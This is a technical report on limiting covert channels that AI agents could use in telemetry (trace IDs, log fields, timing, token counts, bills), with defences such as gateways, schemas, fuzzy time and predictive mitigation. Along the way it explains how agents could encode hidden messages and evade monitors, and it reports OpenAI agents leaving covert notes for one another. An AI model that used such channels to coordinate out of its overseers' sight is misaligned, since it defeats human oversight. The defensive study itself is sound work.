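Trace IDs are usually random, and W3C recommends random generation over other ways of making them unique. Randomness keeps messages out of IDs only if the agent can't influence which value is logged. An agent can influence this if it can supply its own ID, or if it can look at an ID, abandon it and get another.

If the agent keeps generating random IDs until the first *k* bits have a particular value, it needs 2^*k* tries on average, because each ID matches with probability 2^(−*k*). That means an average of 8 tries for 3 bits and about 1,000 for 10 bits, which could identify one plan out of 1,000. W3C notes that tracing vendors can use the random ID to decide which traces to record, so retrying could also affect which traces are kept.

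To prevent this, the runtime should generate each ID in a process that the agent's code can't reach and write it straight to the log. It should never accept an ID from the agent. It should also hide the IDs from the agent, because an agent that can't see them doesn't know when to stop retrying. The runtime should keep records of abandoned steps so that an auditor can notice a large number of retries.

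The way a service generates an ID also affects whether an agent can influence it. W3C describes a scheme in which a service calculates the ID from the current time, so that the recipient can check how the service made it. An agent could influence such an ID by choosing when to start a step. IDs based on a secret key don't have this weakness, and an auditor can check them too.

In the example run with 200 tool calls, this procedure removes the 12,800 bits that an agent could store in span IDs if it chose them. It doesn't change the other fields in the record or the number of IDs, which still shows how many steps the agent took. The procedure takes very little computation. The main inconvenience is that the agent can't quote its own trace ID to a developer debugging a fault, so the developer has to look it up in the runtime.

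### Replacing identifiers at a trust boundary

An agent that runs its own code can still send a web request with a `traceparent` header it made up. The operator can deal with this at a *trust boundary*, the point where requests from untrusted software enter software the operator controls.

In W3C's processing model, a service that receives an invalid `traceparent` header creates a new one and deletes the `tracestate`. This checks only the format. Any 32 hexadecimal digits make a valid trace ID unless they are all zeros, so an encrypted message would pass. A boundary meant to stop messages has to replace valid IDs as well, which W3C permits.

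A gateway discards both trace headers, generates a new random trace ID and decides for itself whether to record the trace. It needs to make that decision because the recipient may otherwise follow the recording flag in the caller's `traceparent`. W3C warns that if a public service always follows the flag, an attacker can overwhelm it with tracing work or run up its bill. An agent could use the same flag to influence which of its requests stay in the log.

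Replacing the headers removes about 3,500 bits of potential covert data per request, assuming the service would have kept 512 characters of `tracestate`. An agent could still encode data in the request's timing, address or contents. OpenAI's agents put messages in the addresses they requested, and new trace IDs would not have affected those messages.

Restarting a trace makes one task appear in the log as two unrelated traces, so W3C wants vendors to do it as rarely as possible and suggests it only in certain cases, such as authentication requests to or from external services. An operator could instead restart every trace that comes from an agent and keep a private table linking the old IDs to the new ones. The table would contain whatever the agent wrote into the old IDs, so agents must not be able to read it.

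A milder option is to delete only the `tracestate` entries that the gateway doesn't recognise. This preserves more of the links between tracing systems, but an agent could write its message under a name that the gateway does recognise.

### Fixed schemas and short lists of values

A *schema* lists the fields a record may contain and the type of each. OpenTelemetry's conventions already do this, but an operator who wants to limit covert channels should also set a maximum length for each field and, where possible, a list of permitted values. The *log collector*, the program that receives and stores telemetry, then drops any field that isn't in the schema and replaces any unlisted value with "other".

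If a field has *n* permitted values, it can hold at most log₂ *n* bits. A 42-character description of letters and spaces can hold about 200 bits, while a choice from eight categories can hold 3. Over 200 tool calls, replacing the description with the category lowers the limit from about 40,000 bits to 600, which is still more than the same run could leave in its durations.

It would be better for the runtime itself to choose the category, based on the tool and the result. A reader would then learn nothing from the category that the other fields didn't already show. The agent could still affect the category by choosing a different tool, but the log already records that choice.

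The schema also needs a limit on the number of records, because OpenAI's agents got around short names by creating more than a million cache entries. If the collector silently dropped records above the limit, an agent could reach it and then act unrecorded. It would be safer for the runtime to stop the run and alert someone.

The main drawback is lost detail. A new kind of failure is logged as "other", and new failures are often the ones investigators most need to understand. Someone also has to update the list whenever the tools change.

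### Cleaning text in the log collector

Some fields, such as the command an agent ran, have too many possible values to reduce to a short list, but an investigator may need them. The collector can still clean the text in these fields before an agent sees it.

*Redaction* replaces part of the text with a neutral label. Operators often use it to remove passwords and personal details, which a scanner finds by looking for known patterns. This doesn't stop covert messages in general. Metere points out that a scanner looking for recognisable secrets will pass a message that hides a key in its spacing. To block a message in an unknown code, the collector has to replace all the text the agent wrote.

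The collector should use new labels for each run, so that a reader can't match entries from different runs. Replacing the text with a hash, a fixed-length code calculated from it, gives weaker protection. Unless the calculation uses a secret key, a reader with a short list of possible messages could hash each one and look for a match.

*Canonical formatting* means writing equivalent values in one standard form. The collector sorts the fields into a fixed order, writes all numbers in one format, removes invisible characters and reduces repeated spaces to one. Without this step, an agent could encode log₂(10!), or almost 22 bits, in the order of ten fields alone, even though most programs ignore the order.

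Canonical formatting keeps logs useful because it removes only differences that readers don't normally use. It doesn't restrict word choice, so an agent can still write a plain sentence. It can also destroy evidence. If an attacker disguised a file's name with identical-looking letters from another alphabet, the cleaned record would show an ordinary file name. The operator should therefore keep the original where agents can't read it.

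### A monitor tested against fifteen codes

Metere's monitor, published in May 2026, combines several of these methods. It checks an agent's outgoing messages rather than the log, but an operator could build a log collector in much the same way.

All outgoing text passes through one point, where the monitor applies ten defences in a fixed order, including an optional service that sends dummy messages. The first stage puts the text into canonical form, so later stages don't have to deal with invisible characters or unusual formatting. Some stages then estimate how much hidden data the message could hold, while others rewrite the message, for example by replacing synonyms with one standard word. The last stages control when and how often the agent can send messages.

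Each stage can pass a message, rewrite it, delay it or cancel it. If a stage that is enforcing its rules crashes, the monitor cancels the message. The exception is an optional stage that uses a second language model to rephrase the text. If that model is unavailable, the message goes out without rephrasing.

The monitor also keeps an allowance of suspicious bits for each destination. It assumes base64, a common way of writing data as text, carries 6 bits per character, so a 100-character block uses up 600 bits. The allowance refills at a set rate, and when it runs out, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages. The estimates are deliberately high, and Metere acknowledges that the monitor may count harmless content, such as a random identifier, against the allowance. An ordinary trace ID could therefore use up part of it.

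To test the monitor, Metere built fifteen encoders that hide random bits in text, images, sound or message timing, and decoders that try to recover them. With every necessary defence switched on, fourteen of the fifteen channels had no measurable capacity left. These fourteen included invisible characters, look-alike letters, field order, spacing, punctuation, synonyms and base64.

The default settings are much weaker because they enforce only the changes that are unlikely to damage a legitimate message, and only report the rest. With them, the monitor closed five of the nine text channels that Metere lists. Spacing, punctuation, synonyms and base64 stayed fully open, though the monitor flagged all four in every trial. The stricter settings might be more practical in a log collector, since nobody is waiting for a reply and a clumsy description does little harm.

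The channel the monitor could limit but not eliminate was the average brightness of an image. Making every image equally bright would ruin the images, so the monitor rounds the brightness to one of eight levels, which leaves at most 3 bits per image. Rounding to two levels leaves at most 1 bit. A sender who uses only one bit per image can get a message through at either setting.

Another image channel uses the order of the images in a batch. Four images can arrive in 24 orders, which gives about 4.6 bits. The monitor removes this channel by sorting the images by their hashes. But an agent that can alter its images and recalculate the hashes could retry until it got the order it wanted, so sorting works only under the same condition as random identifiers. Sorting by a hash with a secret key would be safer.

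The test covered fifteen codes and can't rule out others. Metere recommends adding new encoders as people think of them, and left the rephrasing model out of the main measurements because its output varies. The text trials were also fairly small, with 20 per channel and setting. Metere works for Enclawed, the company whose agent runtime includes the monitor, and an independent group that tried to defeat the monitor might find channels that these encoders missed.

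The monitor also can't reach the metadata attached to a message, and it doesn't see an agent's token counts or tool durations. Even with a perfect filter, an agent could signal one bit by choosing whether to send a message. An agent can influence what the monitor reports about it, so an operator should keep those reports away from other agents.

### Controlling who reads the log

The defences above change what goes into the log, which can make it less useful as evidence. The operator can instead keep the full log and restrict access to it, so that later runs can't read any messages left there.

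One approach is to keep a separate store for each customer or agent. The runtime writes every record to the right store, and an agent's search tool gets a key to only one of them. Older systems divided shared resources in a similar way. The National Computer Security Center found that dividing memory between security levels could waste a lot of it, but that dividing the names of certain Unix objects had no significant effect on performance. Dividing log stores is probably more like dividing names, because disk space is cheap and one store doesn't need to borrow from another.

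Separate stores prevent agents that work for different customers from signalling each other through the log, but two runs that share a store can still pass information this way. If agents must not keep state between runs, each agent should be able to search only the records of its current run. With these restrictions, an agent can no longer learn from earlier failures or notice a fault that affects several customers at once.

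The same idea applies to charges. The Center noted that a system can eliminate the billing channel by producing separate accounts for each security level. If each customer has a separate budget, one customer's agents can't use the remaining balance to signal to another customer's agents. But successive runs for the same customer still share a balance, unless the operator gives each run a fixed allowance and hides the total balance from it.

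Operators can also give agents totals instead of individual records. Each total must cover a minimum number of runs, such as 50, so that an agent can't isolate one run. The groups of runs must also be fixed. If an agent can request the total over 50 runs and then over the same 50 plus one more, it can subtract the first from the second to get the extra run's value. Totals are less useful than individual records for finding an unusual fault, which may affect only one run.

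Delaying agents' access to new records would block some covert uses of the log. If agents had to wait a week, short-lived keys would expire before they could be read, though passwords and plans might still be useful. Agents working at the same time also couldn't coordinate through the log the way OpenAI's agents did through the package cache. A delay doesn't suit fault-diagnosis agents, which need current records.

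Human investigators can keep access to everything, but they may need AI to read it, as when METR used AI to read most of the transcripts from OpenAI. An agent that reads the full record could receive any signal in it. The operator can limit the risk by running the investigating agent in isolation, with no way to contact other agents, and sending its findings only to people. Using a different model from the one under investigation might also help, since two copies of the same model are more likely to share a code.

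### How long should operators keep logs?

Deleting logs sooner leaves less for a later run to read, but it doesn't protect the next run, which may start a minute later.

Short retention also makes incidents harder to investigate. OpenAI's agents began leaving notes for one another in May 2026, and the attack on Hugging Face began on July 9. If OpenAI had deleted its logs after 30 days, the records of the first notes would have been gone before the attack began. Incomplete records cause problems too. METR, for example, had to estimate action times that were missing.

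If a customer disputes a charge, the operator has to show which model the agent used, how many tokens it consumed and what they cost, but doesn't need the agent's commands or descriptions. The operator could therefore delete that text and keep the other details in a billing store until the dispute period ends.

The EU's AI Act will soon give some operators less choice about what they log. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks or substantial changes to the system, and to monitoring its operation and monitoring it after release.

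The Act specifies the minimum data to log only for certain biometric systems. These systems must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who checked the result. For other systems, aai-institute's *Record keeping* advises operators to decide what to log based on the system's purpose and a risk assessment. It also mentions a draft international standard that will give more detailed guidance.

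Providers, which develop high-risk systems or sell them under their own name, must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to activemind.legal's *Article 19*. The period must also suit the system's purpose, so it may need to be longer. Other EU or national laws, particularly those on personal data, can change the minimum. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the six-month minimum also applies to deployers, which use these systems.

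These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, sets the following dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

Systems on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

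An ordinary coding agent probably isn't high-risk, but an agent that screens job applicants probably is. An operator who relied on a 180-day log for such an agent would fall just short of the six-month minimum, which is 181 to 184 days.

Articles 12, 19 and 26 require organisations to record events and keep the logs, but not to let agents read them. An operator can therefore keep the full record for six months or more and delete the agents' copy after a week. At 20 runs a day, a week of durations could hold at most 56,000 bits. Removing fields from the full record is riskier, because the operator may later need them for one of the purposes in Article 12.

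### One record before and after

Suppose a coding agent runs some tests and one fails. The agent's code also adds its own tracing headers to a request it sends to an internal service, and the runtime copies those headers into the record. The operator applies the defences to a copy of the record and keeps the original for investigators.

The table shows the two versions, assuming the agent has 12 tools, the project has 16 test folders, and the schema allows six results, including success.

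| Field | Original | Cleaned copy | Most the cleaned field can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace ID | 128 bits that the agent supplied | New random ID | 0 bits from the agent |
| `tracestate` | 512 characters | Deleted | 0 bits |
| Tool | `run_tests` | `run_tests` | 3.6 bits |
| Description | "Run the parser tests after the date fix" | Deleted | 0 bits |
| Test folder | A full file path | `parser` | 4 bits |
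| Result | "Expected 14 May but got 5 April" | `test_failure` | 2.6 bits |
| Start time | 10:42:07.318 | Unchanged | Depends on how precisely the agent controls it |
| Duration | 41,373 milliseconds | Unchanged | Depends on how precisely the agent controls it |
| Output tokens | 1,946 | Unchanged | Depends on how precisely the agent controls it |

The headers and description in the original could hold more than 3,500 bits. In the cleaned copy, the tool, folder and result can together hold about 10 bits per call, or about 2,000 bits over 200 calls. The real figure would be much lower, because the agent has to run the right tests to do its job and can't freely choose whether they pass. But even a small part of 2,000 bits could be enough for a 128-bit key.

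The operator could therefore withhold the cleaned copy from most agents too, and show them only a daily status for each tool: normal, slow or failing. With twelve tools and three possible statuses, the report can carry at most 19 bits per day, however many runs there are. A single run among 20 could rarely set all twelve statuses, though a group of runs working together might.

A fault-diagnosis agent would also need to see when each step started and how long it took to find out why the tests have become slow. None of the defences applied here has changed those times.

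## How can signals in timing, counts and bills be limited?

An agent runtime can give a step any unused identifier, because identifiers only have to be unique, but a duration is a measurement of what happened. If the tests took 41 seconds, the runtime has to record 41 seconds, record something less precise, or make the step take a different amount of time. The same options apply to token counts and charges. The agent influences the number of steps, the duration and the cost of every run through the way it works.

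Moskowitz and Kang argue that practical secure systems can never eliminate covert channels, partly because reliable systems need acknowledgements, and the timing of an acknowledgement can carry a message. But designers can reduce a channel's capacity by adding noise, so that each symbol carries less information, or by making each symbol take longer to send. Both usually hurt performance.

Slowing the symbols down helps much less when the channel is a log, because a slower run can leave just as many bits in the log. The number of different values the reader can tell apart matters more.

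### Making clocks and shared values noisy

Fuzzy time is a set of techniques that Hu described for the security kernel of Digital Equipment Corporation's VAX computers. It was a response to very fast timing channels, such as one that used the bus, the shared connection between a computer's processors and its memory. To send a 1, the sender spent a millisecond flooding the bus with requests, and to send a 0, it left the bus alone. The receiver measured how quickly its own requests went through. This channel could carry over 1,000 bits per second.

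The receiver needs an accurate clock to do this, so fuzzy time takes the clock away. Gray, in *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel*, explains the steps:

1. The kernel holds back every event that a program could use as a clock, such as a timer signal or the end of a disk operation.
2. It delivers the events together at the next tick of a "fuzzy clock", which ticks at random intervals averaging 20 milliseconds.
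3. It updates the time that programs can see only at these ticks, and rounds it to a tenth of a second.

The receiver now gets about 50 readings per second instead of 1,000. Each processor also has its own fuzzy clock, so the sender can't detect when one reading ends and the next begins.

The National Computer Security Center put the slowdown from fuzzy time at 5% to 6% on a VAX system and considered the technique practical even where performance matters a lot. Gray points out that this figure measures processor use, and that nobody had analysed the effect on response times. A disk request waits for one tick before it goes out, and the reply waits for another before it comes back.

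How well fuzzy time worked is less clear. Hu reported that it reduced the bus channel to under ten bits per second, but the designers told Gray that they had written one pair of programs to exploit the channel and timed them, which gives only a lower bound on its capacity. Trostle (1993) analysed a mathematical model of a fuzzy-time system with the same average tick of 20 milliseconds and predicted a covert channel of roughly 50 bits per second. Gray proposed an alternative that keeps clocks accurate and switches the bus at random between a secure mode and an ordinary one. Its advantage is that designers can calculate how much capacity they remove for a given loss of speed.

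An agent reading a log learns when events happened from the recorded times, so the equivalent of fuzzy time is to show agents coarser timestamps, which doesn't delay anything. An agent that watches events as they happen is harder to limit, because it can get the time from a website or estimate it by counting its own steps.

Another old method is *spurious activity*, in which the system runs dummy programs that change the shared value at random, so the receiver often reads a change that the sender didn't make. According to the National Computer Security Center, Tsai and Gligor found that this can remove up to about 75% of a typical channel's capacity, but the dummy programs slow the system down.

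Moskowitz and Kang give a database example in which adding noise limits signalling but slows honest users considerably. An update goes through only if every user's copy of the database accepts it, so one user can signal another by rejecting an update. Suppose there are 13 other users, and the system makes every user randomly reject 10% of updates. By their formulas, the channel's capacity falls from 1 bit per attempt to about 0.15 bits, but an honest user needs almost five attempts on average to get an update through.

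For agents, spurious activity would mean dummy runs. These could obscure a signal in a shared budget or quota, because they change the same total. They wouldn't obscure a duration in the log, because later activity doesn't overwrite existing entries. Dummy runs also cost money, and an operator can hide the exact balance just as well by adding a random amount to the figure agents see.

### Delaying acknowledgements

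*A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993) describes a device designed at the US Naval Research Laboratory. A public system may send messages to a secret one, and needs acknowledgements so that it can resend any that are lost. But a malicious program in the secret system can signal back by acknowledging some messages quickly and others slowly.

The pump sits between the two systems. It stores each message in a buffer, acknowledges it, and passes it on when the secret system is ready. This works until the buffer is full. Then the public system has to wait for the secret one to take a message, so the secret system controls the delay again.

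To keep the buffer from filling up, the pump slows the public system to about the secret system's recent pace. It delays each acknowledgement by a random amount, chosen so that the average wait matches a moving average of the secret system's last *m* response times. If neither system is malicious, the delays barely affect performance, because the public system can't keep sending messages faster than the secret one accepts them anyway. If the secret system slows down to send a signal, the moving average rises and all its later signals slow down too.

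The random delay must have no fixed maximum. If the pump picked delays evenly between 0 and 10 seconds, an acknowledgement that took 12 seconds could only mean that the secret system had held it up. That signal would get through without any noise. Kang and Moskowitz therefore use an exponential distribution, in which long delays are rare but always possible.

If the fastest possible acknowledgement takes *O* seconds and the buffer holds *n* messages, the pump lowers the bound on capacity from 1/*O* to 1/(*nO*) bits per second, as long as *m* is at least *n*. With *O* = 1 and *n* = 100, the most that could leak in two hours falls from 7,200 bits to 72. The bound isn't fully proved, because the secret system could also signal by changing the moving average, and Kang and Moskowitz argue only informally that this wouldn't be faster.

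In an agent system, a pump would suit a one-way hand-off, such as a web-browsing agent passing documents to an agent that handles customer records. The pump would make it much harder for the second agent to signal through response times recorded in the first agent's spans. It wouldn't suit most tool calls, because the calling agent needs the tool's answer as well as an acknowledgement.

### Releasing results on a schedule

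*Predictive mitigation* lets answers through but controls when they come out. *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) puts a "mitigator" around a program to delay its outputs. It shows that this can keep the leak below any limit the designer chooses, though a lower limit makes the system slower. *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems* (Zhang, Askarov and Myers) extends the method to services that answer requests.

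The mitigator predicts how long each request will take. If the answer is ready early, the mitigator holds it until the predicted time, so an observer learns nothing from the delay. If the answer is late, the mitigator records a miss and predicts longer times for later requests.

Suppose a runtime starts by predicting 1 second for every tool call and doubles the prediction after each miss. If no call can take longer than 300 seconds, nine doublings are enough, since 2⁹ = 512. Someone reading the log can learn nothing from the timing except when these doublings happened, even if the log contains thousands of calls.

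One slow tool would soon make every other tool slow. The mitigator can avoid this by making a separate prediction for each type of request, but then each type can leak separately. Zhang and colleagues use a compromise called a *grace period*. Each type has its own prediction for its first *l* misses, after which a further miss ties it to a prediction based on the misses of all types. For *M* requests of *R* types, with a longest possible time of *T* seconds, the leak is at most

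log₂(*M* + 1) × [(*R* − 1)(*l* + 1) + log₂(*T* + 1) + 1] bits.

They tested this on a web page that made 49 requests, with *l* = 5. When they sorted the requests into seven types, the page took about 30% longer to load, and the bound stayed under 850 bits for 100,000 requests. With only two types, the bound was lower but the loading time almost tripled.

The example agent makes 200 calls per run and 720,000 in 180 days. The table below applies the formula to this agent with a limit of 300 seconds per call.

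| Predictions | Bound for one run | Bound for 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| One for all tools | 71 bits | 180 bits |
| Separate ones for 12 tools, with *l* = 5 | 576 bits | 1,464 bits |

For one short run with 12 tools, the bound doesn't help, because it is higher than the 400 bits that four freely chosen durations could hold. Over 180 days, it is far below the 1.44 million bits that these durations could otherwise hold. The runtime gets this benefit only if it keeps its predictions from one run to the next. If it reset them each time, every run could leak separately.

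The protection also has a gap, because Zhang and colleagues assume that the time and type of each request are public. An agent could still signal through its choice of when to call a tool and which tool to call.

*Mirage* (2026) controls the release of language-model responses to stop customers from learning what is in a shared cache. When it padded every response, legitimate requests that used the cache took 476 milliseconds. Relaxing this slightly, with a "grace budget" of one, cut the time to 44 milliseconds. The attacker still succeeded only 12% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. These figures come from tests of a small model and a cache side channel, but they suggest controlled release doesn't always have to be slow.

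### Delaying the work or blurring the record

An operator can apply most of these ideas in two ways.

| Signal | Change the work itself | Change only what agents can read |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Release tool results at fixed times | Round durations and timestamps |
| Output size | Pad outputs to a few fixed sizes | Round the recorded sizes |
| Token count | Generate filler text | Group counts into broad ranges |
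| Charge | Run dummy tasks | Round charges or add up many runs |

The operator has to change the work itself only if the receiver can observe that work directly. For example, another agent waiting for the same tool can notice when the tool becomes free, and an outside website can time the requests it receives. If the receiver can observe the work only through the log, giving it a less precise copy of the log is enough, and the agent can run at full speed.

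Suppose a tool call can take up to 60 seconds and the log records durations in whole seconds. The agent can choose from 60 values, so each call can carry up to log₂ 60, or 5.9 bits. If agents see only durations rounded up to the next 30 seconds, two values remain (30 and 60), and the maximum falls to 1 bit per call. Over 200 calls, the maximum falls from 1,181 bits to 200. Rounding to the nearest 30 seconds would be slightly less effective because it would leave three values (0, 30 and 60).

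The runtime also has to restrict the other times in the record. If it rounded the duration but left exact start and finish times, a reader could calculate the exact duration from them. Rounding the start times to 30-second windows isn't enough either. A two-hour run contains 240 windows, and an agent that could spread 200 calls over them freely could store about 430 bits in the pattern. It would be safer to show agents only the order of the calls.

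Rounding also doesn't always force the agent to make large changes. If durations are rounded up to the next multiple of 30 seconds, adding two seconds to a 29-second call changes its recorded duration from 30 to 60 seconds.

Charges need similar treatment. If a runtime rounds a balance between $0 and $500 to the nearest $50, a new run sees one of 11 values, which is about 3.5 bits. But the run could then spend small amounts until the displayed balance changed, and calculate the exact balance from the total it had spent. The runtime can prevent this by updating the displayed balance only once a day. Showing only totals for fixed groups of runs would also help.

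### Why repetition defeats random noise

Random noise makes a single value hard to read, but a sender can repeat the signal. Suppose an agent makes a call 10 seconds longer to send a 1, and the runtime adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 30 seconds to the recorded duration. A reader who knows how long the call would take without the signal, and sees only one recorded duration, will guess the bit correctly about 57% of the time.

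If the agent uses all 200 calls to send the same bit, the reader can average the 200 values. Averaging *k* values shrinks the noise by a factor of √*k*, so it falls to about 2.1 seconds and the reader will be right about 99% of the time. The noise has reduced the message from hundreds of bits to a single bit, which may still be enough.

The runtime must also add the noise to each entry's duration only once and store the result. If it drew new noise for every lookup, a reader could recover the true duration by looking up the same entry repeatedly.

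Releasing every result after a fixed time prevents a reader from recovering a signal by averaging repeated entries. If the runtime releases every result after exactly 60 seconds and records 60 seconds, a reader learns no more from 200 entries than from one. This fails only if a call misses its deadline, so predictive mitigation has to limit the number of misses. Rounding is similar, because two durations that round to the same value look identical however often the agent repeats them.

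Studies of network traffic also suggest that noise is a weak defence. Metere cites earlier work showing that random delays and adaptive padding still leak information, and that only a truly constant sending rate defeats a determined analyst. McDonald and Bar Or tested random padding on GPT-4o mini, one of the hardest models to protect from their traffic analysis, and their classifier's score fell only from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending tokens in groups of five, which hides detail without adding noise, lowered the score from 98.2% to 94.8%. They also tested dummy packets, which they preferred to constant timing because users still get responses quickly.

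### A design that bounds the leak

*AgenticOS*, the operating-system design published in June 2026, combines several of these methods. It lists four kinds of covert channel that would remain after the system had blocked an agent's direct access to files and networks:

- The agent can vary the time between its calls.
- It can choose between acceptable outputs of different lengths.
- It can make a call or not make it.
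- It can choose between acceptable summaries, wordings or orders.

The system would batch outgoing requests into fixed time windows. It would send outputs in fixed-size blocks, padded with random data where needed, and restrict sensitive outputs to templates. Limiting the rate of calls would reduce the signalling that remains.

Fixed windows hide the exact time of a call, but not whether the agent made one. Hiding that would take dummy calls. Fixed blocks also leak some information, because a reader can count them.

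The aim is to limit these channels rather than remove them, but *AgenticOS* doesn't give a limit in bits. The paper describes a concept and reports no measurements of capacity or speed, so it is evidence that designers now consider these channels, but not that the proposed defences work.

The design also includes functions that tell an agent the correct time and its remaining resource budget. The time function provides the accurate clock that fuzzy time is meant to remove. If several runs shared a budget, the budget function would let each run see how much the others had used.

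### What these defences cost

The most obvious drawback is delay. If a runtime releases tool results only every 30 seconds, each result waits an average of 15 seconds. For 200 calls made one after another, that adds 50 minutes to a two-hour run. *AgenticOS* acknowledges that fixed windows may add latency beyond the time its security checks take.

Older systems could often avoid this slowdown by delaying only rare error messages. The National Computer Security Center advised against adding delays to channels based on counters, because ordinary programs use counters all the time. The same is true of durations and token counts in agent runs. The Center also recommended making delays adjustable, so that administrators could measure how much each one slowed the system.

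Padding wastes computation. If a model has to pad every answer to 2,000 tokens, a 500-token answer uses four times as many output tokens as it needs. Rounding the recorded count avoids this waste.

Rounding actual bills would cause disputes. If an operator rounded each run's charge up to the next dollar, customers would overpay by about 50 cents per run on average, or $1,800 over the 3,600 runs in 180 days. The operator should charge the exact amount and round only the figure that agents see. Lampson's customer faced a harder problem because he didn't trust the person who received the bill.

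Less precise records also make faults harder to diagnose. If a test slows from 31 seconds to 55, an agent that sees durations rounded up to 30-second steps will read 60 both times and miss the problem. If the test slows from 29 seconds to 31, the agent will conclude that it now takes twice as long.

The same problem can affect anomaly detection. *AgenticOS* proposes monitoring for unusual call rates and output sizes, but its other defences are meant to make call times and output sizes look alike. Monitoring and these defences can work together if the monitoring system receives the original values and agents receive only the processed ones.

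### When is a bounded leak acceptable?

The main reason to accept a small leak is that removing the last few bits could mean making every call equally slow and every answer equally long, which would make many agents useless. Some leaks also do little harm. The National Computer Security Center suggested that channels of 1,000 to 10,000 bits per second might be acceptable in a system that held only Secret and Top Secret information, if nothing could leak below the Secret level. Similarly, if two coding runs work on the same project with the same permissions, a signal from one to the other reveals no data that the second run couldn't already read.

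That argument is about secrecy, though. Two runs with identical permissions could still use a few bits to agree on a plan.

The limit may also be wrong. The designers of fuzzy time had a working system but couldn't calculate its capacity, and Trostle's model predicted a rate at least five times the one they reported. Agent runtimes are harder to model, and a new version of a language model might control its durations or token counts more precisely than the version the operator tested. Even a small capacity per run adds up over many runs. The 200 bits that remain per run after rounding to 30 seconds would total 720,000 bits over 180 days.

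Rounding the figures agents can read still seems worth doing in most cases, because it takes little effort and doesn't slow the work down. Adding real delays is harder to justify unless another agent or an outsider can observe the timing directly. For runs that handle passwords or keys, even 1 bit per call is too much, so the operator should keep later runs from reading those records at all.
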